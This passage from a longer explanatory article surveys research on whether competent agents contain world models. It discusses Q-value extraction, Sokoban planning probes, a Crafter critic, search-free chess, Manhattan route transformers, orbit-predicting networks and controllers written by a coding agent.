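To see whether better agents have better models, Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with neural networks of 42 sizes, ten times per size. The rank correlation between an agent's performance and its model's error was −0.98, so ranking the networks by performance gave almost the same order as ranking them by model accuracy. This doesn't show that the model caused the performance, because a larger network can fit Q-values better, which should improve both the agent's choices and any model an observer calculates from those values.

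### Is the model in the agent?

The theorems apply to the Q-values of any policy, even a bad one, as long as those values correctly predict the reward that the policy will earn. For example, a robot that moves at random can encode a complete model if its Q-values are accurate.

A competent robot can also have values that reveal nothing useful. If we add 1 to all the Q-values for the goal of opening the three-position door, the robot makes the same choices, because every action's value rises by the same amount. But the values no longer satisfy the Bellman equation for the real door, and the observer's calculation now gives a probability of −0.16 that a push opens it. These results therefore don't show that competence requires a model. They also don't cover agents that never learn Q-values or that can't see the full state.

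An observer also can't rely on the fact that only one model fits. Letcher and colleagues prove that with at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values yields a unique best-fitting model, even before training has converged. If the extraction allows only valid probabilities, the result will look like a model even when the values make no sense. Using more goals than states provides a check, because the equations will then usually be inconsistent unless the values fit a single model. *World Value Functions* (2022), which had already inferred transitions from the values of many goals, reports that planning with those transitions early in training was harmful because the values were still wrong.

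When M has full rank and the Q-values are accurate, the information about the dynamics must come from the agent's values, because the result doesn't depend on the extraction's initial guess. The observer still needs the reward function to interpret those values. In Reacher, where four goals don't guarantee a unique answer, the form of the extraction network may supply part of the model. The network assumes small changes from the current state, which helps, especially because the extraction sampled joint speeds only between −1 and 1 while one of the new goals required speeds of 2.

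Even when an agent's values fully determine a model, that only means the model can be recovered from them. The robot at the three-position door compares 0.93 for pushing with 1 for the motor and picks the larger number, without ever subtracting 0.9 and dividing by 0.1 to find that a push works three times in ten. If it cared only about the next step, with γ = 0, its Q-value for an open door would be 0.3. With a longer horizon, the Q-value combines that probability with the value of what might happen afterwards, and extracting the model requires separating the two. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) looks for a model in the values without solving for the dynamics, by changing one detail of a game state at a time.

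## Which competent systems seem to work without a world model?

A competent system without a world model would refute the 2025 theorem only if it met all of the theorem's assumptions. Many apparent counterexamples don't, usually because they pursue a single goal. Researchers have found world models inside others, and in some cases the evidence is inconclusive.

### One task and constant feedback

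One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered around the offices at MIT and collected soda cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed on something. The arm didn't keep track of where the can came from, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would pull back as usual.

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler vehicles. In one, two light sensors at the front each drive the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle steers towards the lamp. The same wiring works in heavy and light vehicles, so an observer can't tell from the wiring alone how sharply a vehicle turns.

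The cognitive scientist Randall Beer evolved small neural networks to control a simulated agent that slides from side to side while objects fall towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It moves back and forth under each object before catching or avoiding it, so some of the information it needs may be in its position rather than in its network.

A fielder can catch a high ball with a similarly simple rule. Once the ball is in the air, the fielder watches it and runs so that the angle of gaze above the horizontal stays constant. This keeps the ball's height above eye level in fixed proportion to its horizontal distance from the fielder, so that distance shrinks to zero as the ball comes down. At 45 degrees, for example, a ball 20 metres above eye level is 20 metres away along the ground, and a ball 2 metres above eye level is 2 metres away. The fielder doesn't need to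 know the ball's speed, the wind or the strength of gravity, but does need to run fast enough to hold the angle. The same rule would work on the Moon, so an observer couldn't infer the strength of gravity from it.

The 2025 theorem does not apply to any of these systems, because each has one narrow task and receives feedback until the task is finished. Virgo and colleagues name Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem. Virgo and colleagues' own theorem covers such systems, but the beliefs it ascribes to them may be trivial.

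A small change to the task can make prediction necessary. Suppose the fielder has to choose, before moving, between going for the catch and covering a base. The right choice depends on whether the fielder can reach the ball in time, and the fielder can't tell that in advance from the steady-gaze rule. The robot at the sticky door faces the same problem when it sets its lamp before the first push.

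According to Richens and colleagues, Brooks held that all intelligent behaviour could emerge without explicit representations of the world, a much broader claim than his robots supported. Trained networks are a better test of that claim.

### A Sokoban agent that plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push, such as one into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game over 250 million steps of model-free training. The agent's network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues note that agents of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero plans with an explicit learned model.

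The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, from which side the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible prediction for each. Probes that used only the 32 units at the square's position in one layer of the network did far better than probes that used the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

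Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the "never" pattern to the squares of the short route and a direction to the first square of the long route. With these edits in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. In another 200 levels, similar edits made the agent push a box along the longer of two routes 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. These box edits were less effective in the first layer, where they worked only 56.2% of the time.

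The edits marked only the start of the long route, so the agent must have found the rest of it from the layout of the level. The probes are therefore unlikely to have detected merely a by-product of the agent's decisions.

The plans largely meet Li and colleagues' conditions for a learned, causal model, except that they describe the future course of the game instead of its present state. A full transition model would also cover pushes that the agent rejects, which the probes don't test for. In some examples, the agent seems to plan an obvious route, find that it won't work and replace it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues present this as qualitative evidence, so it doesn't show how much information the agent has about the routes it abandons.

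The Sokoban agent therefore contains at least a partial model, although the 2025 theorem doesn't require it to, because the agent has only one goal and Sokoban isn't a communicating environment (some pushes are irreversible). The result shows that training without prediction can produce planning, but not that every strong Sokoban player must plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of Sokoban network. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

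### What the critic knows in Crafter

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent sees only the area around it and earns a point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and mining a diamond. It also gains or loses 0.1 points when its health changes.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* examines an agent after 10 billion steps of model-free training. The researchers tested its critic, the network's estimate of future reward, by changing a few details of a game state and checking whether the estimates came out in the order they expected from the rules:

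| Rule | Expected order | States that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe | Diamond with pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 96% of 3,483 |
| Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe | Iron with pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 88% of 6,567 |
| Only a ripe plant is edible | Ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99% of 1,883 |
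| Water matters most to a weak, thirsty agent | Visible water adds the most value when health and water reserves are both low | 82% of 9,473 |

A critic can pass the diamond test every time without any information about how diamonds and iron pickaxes are related. Suppose it independently adds 0.5 for any diamond in view and 0.3 for an iron pickaxe. Its estimate is then 0.8 with both, 0.5 with only the diamond, 0.3 with only the pickaxe and zero with neither. The iron test has the same weakness, and the plant test changes only one detail.

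Another result makes this simple explanation less likely. When the researchers swapped early-game and late-game inventories, the late-game inventory lowered the estimate in 89% of cases, whichever state it went into. The critic seems to treat possessions as a sign that the agent has already earned most of the available points. A pickaxe without a diamond may therefore lower the estimate, but the pass rate for the diamond test doesn't establish this.

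The water test is better evidence. In 98% of the low-health states, visible water raised the estimate more for a thirsty agent than for one with full reserves. A critic that gave water a fixed value could not pass this test. But a critic can learn from past rewards that water is valuable to thirsty agents without encoding how much a drink would restore. The work on Q-values showed that correct values for one reward can be compatible with many environments.

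The states also came from favourable moments. In the diamond test, the agent already had the right pickaxe and was about to mine the diamond in front of it. The water test used states five steps before a drink. These tests show little about whether the critic anticipates events hundreds of steps ahead, and they all come from a single training run.

The agent found a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 games and ended 69% of them by walking into lava. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring. Losing a unit of health and regaining it ten steps later gives a discounted reward of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, while death in lava carries no penalty. Once the agent has few achievements left, dying can therefore earn it more reward than surviving. A second agent with a two-point penalty for death stopped walking into lava.

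The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to the Crafter agent because the agent has a single reward and a partial view, and death in its world is permanent. The tests show that its critic combines several relevant facts, but they don't establish whether it contains a model of the transitions.

### Chess without search

Chess has a single goal but requires much broader skill. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a chess engine's evaluations. The transformer reached grandmaster level in online blitz games by scoring the legal moves and playing the highest-scoring one, without searching through continuations. The engine did search to produce its evaluations, so the network learned from the results of that search.

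There are far more than 10⁴⁰ possible chess positions, so the network can't be a table that lists them all. It must use regularities that many positions share. It might use them to simulate the next few moves internally, or to predict the result directly from patterns in the position. Bush and colleagues mention a 2024 study that found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but didn't investigate whether the network had a broader capacity to plan.

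The network can play from a wide range of positions, but it takes no goal as an input, so nobody can tell it to lose quickly or to bring a knight to a particular corner. Chess also isn't a communicating environment, since pawns never move backwards and captured pieces don't return. The 2025 theorem therefore doesn't apply, and playing strength alone doesn't show what kind of model the network has.

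### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A navigation system has many goals, one for each destination. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The network had to infer its current position from the origin and the turns so far.

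After training on shortest routes, a network produced the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations. Nearly all of its preferred next turns were legal. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

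Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The network scored 0.10 out of 1 on this compression test. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the second network's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers.

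A more practical weakness was that the shortest-route network handled detours badly. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely. When this had a 1% chance of happening at each turn, only 66% of the network's routes remained valid, and at 10% only 6% did. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at the 1% rate about 68% of routes that long would have no detour. The network therefore seems to have failed on almost all routes that included a detour.

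The network's failure on detours puts it outside the 2025 theorem, even though it could reach many destinations. "Turn east here, then go to the station" is a goal with two ordered parts, and an agent with low regret on such goals would have to cope with the detour. The network was competent only at reaching destinations by routes like those in its training data.

The random-walk network has a different problem. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found an accurate map. They compared networks with different training data:

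| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections that the researchers could reliably decode | Streets whose far end a probe could identify | Success with frequent hostile detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 17% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 0.52 | 99.6% | 89% | 63% |

Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the random-walk network used this map. They edited its activity so that it encoded a different position, at another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination. In another test, they activated the pattern for one intersection and fed the network a turn. For 77% of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other intersection's. This is evidence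 of an internal transition model, because the network combines a state and an action to find the next state.

The network makes mistakes because it sometimes loses track of which intersection it is at. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long journeys that remain far from their destination, which were rare in training, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and another may become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

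The researchers checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The low scores therefore don't show that the network mistook where the routes ended. When the researchers continually strengthened the pattern for the true position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of its position therefore explains some of the network's failures, but many remained after this change.

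*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reduces another source of error by testing only on journeys that don't require longer plans than those in training. Its networks also learn to predict their own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network trained this way encoded 95% of streets, compared with 82% for a network of the same size without the extra training.

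The random-walk network therefore does contain a model. A map reconstructed from its behaviour is poor because behaviour depends on both what the network has stored and how reliably the network uses it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure has the same limitation. The shortest-route network is a better example of skill without a good map, and it lost that skill as soon as it had to leave its usual routes.

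### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's laws. They trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions of the other forces were poor. They repeated the test with more solar systems and searched for a formula that described its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, three of which didn't depend on the planet's distance from the sun. A comparison network that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law each time.

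This isn't a counterexample to the theorems either. The network takes no actions and has no goals, so its regret isn't defined. It is even a good world model by the definition in most of the theorems, since it accurately predicts the next state. Vafa and colleagues use a stronger definition. They require the network, after a little training on a new task, to generalise as if it were using the true masses, positions and velocities.

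They found a similar gap in the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, a network often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal next moves as the real one. It had recovered enough of the board for its original training task. A network's model can therefore be adequate for that task but not for other tasks in the same world.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit result depends heavily on the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols represented neighbouring positions. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its internal codes with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make long predictions stable.

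The amount of history then determined what the network learned. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler did. With a short one, it developed an internal representation of force. The physics helps explain this. If r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, then over a short time step Δt,

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + a(Δt)².

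A network that is given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the distance to the sun. One that is given a long stretch of the orbit can predict the next point from the shape of the curve. Both methods predict the orbit, so accuracy on that task doesn't show which one a network uses. If the sun's mass suddenly changed, a network that computes the acceleration could use the new mass, while one that continued the old ellipse would predict the wrong positions.

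### Language models and the programs they write

In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about the seating order of three people. It solved all of them when the clues fixed the order. But when two sets of clues left the same seating orders open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and its score on this compression test was 0.21. GPT-4 is much older than current models, so this result doesn't show how they would perform.

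A more recent study separates the system that uses a world model from the system that acts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the source code of games and control tasks. The source code is a complete world model, since it specifies what every action does. The agent wrote a controller for each task, tested it and revised it. The finished controllers ran without the language model or the source code and received the same observations as their competitors.

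The controllers outperformed model-free learners on 15 of 16 online tasks and usually required much less practice. In one task, where the player has to find a key and open a door, the coding agent needed about 1,800 steps to reach the target success rate, while a leading model-based learner needed 400,000. The controllers did less well on tasks that require precise movement, such as simulated walking.

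Some of their rules are as direct as Herbert's. In a StarCraft battle, one type of unit retreats when the nearest visible enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units. The threshold is larger just after the unit has attacked. An observer can't work out from this rule how much damage the enemy does. The coding agent could look that up when it wrote the rule, but the controller doesn't need it during the battle. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover this controller because it has only one fixed task.

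Zhang and colleagues also tested controllers that follow instructions, such as going to a red ball or placing one object next to another. Even without example games, the coding agent wrote controllers that succeeded every time on six sets of these tasks. These controllers are closer to the agents in the theorem because they accept different goals, but their success doesn't show that they could handle every sequence of goals up to some depth.

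People can read these controllers' code, so checking them for a model is easier than checking a neural network. A controller has a model as a separate component if one routine calculates where each move would lead and another searches through the results, but not if it goes directly from observations and instructions to actions.
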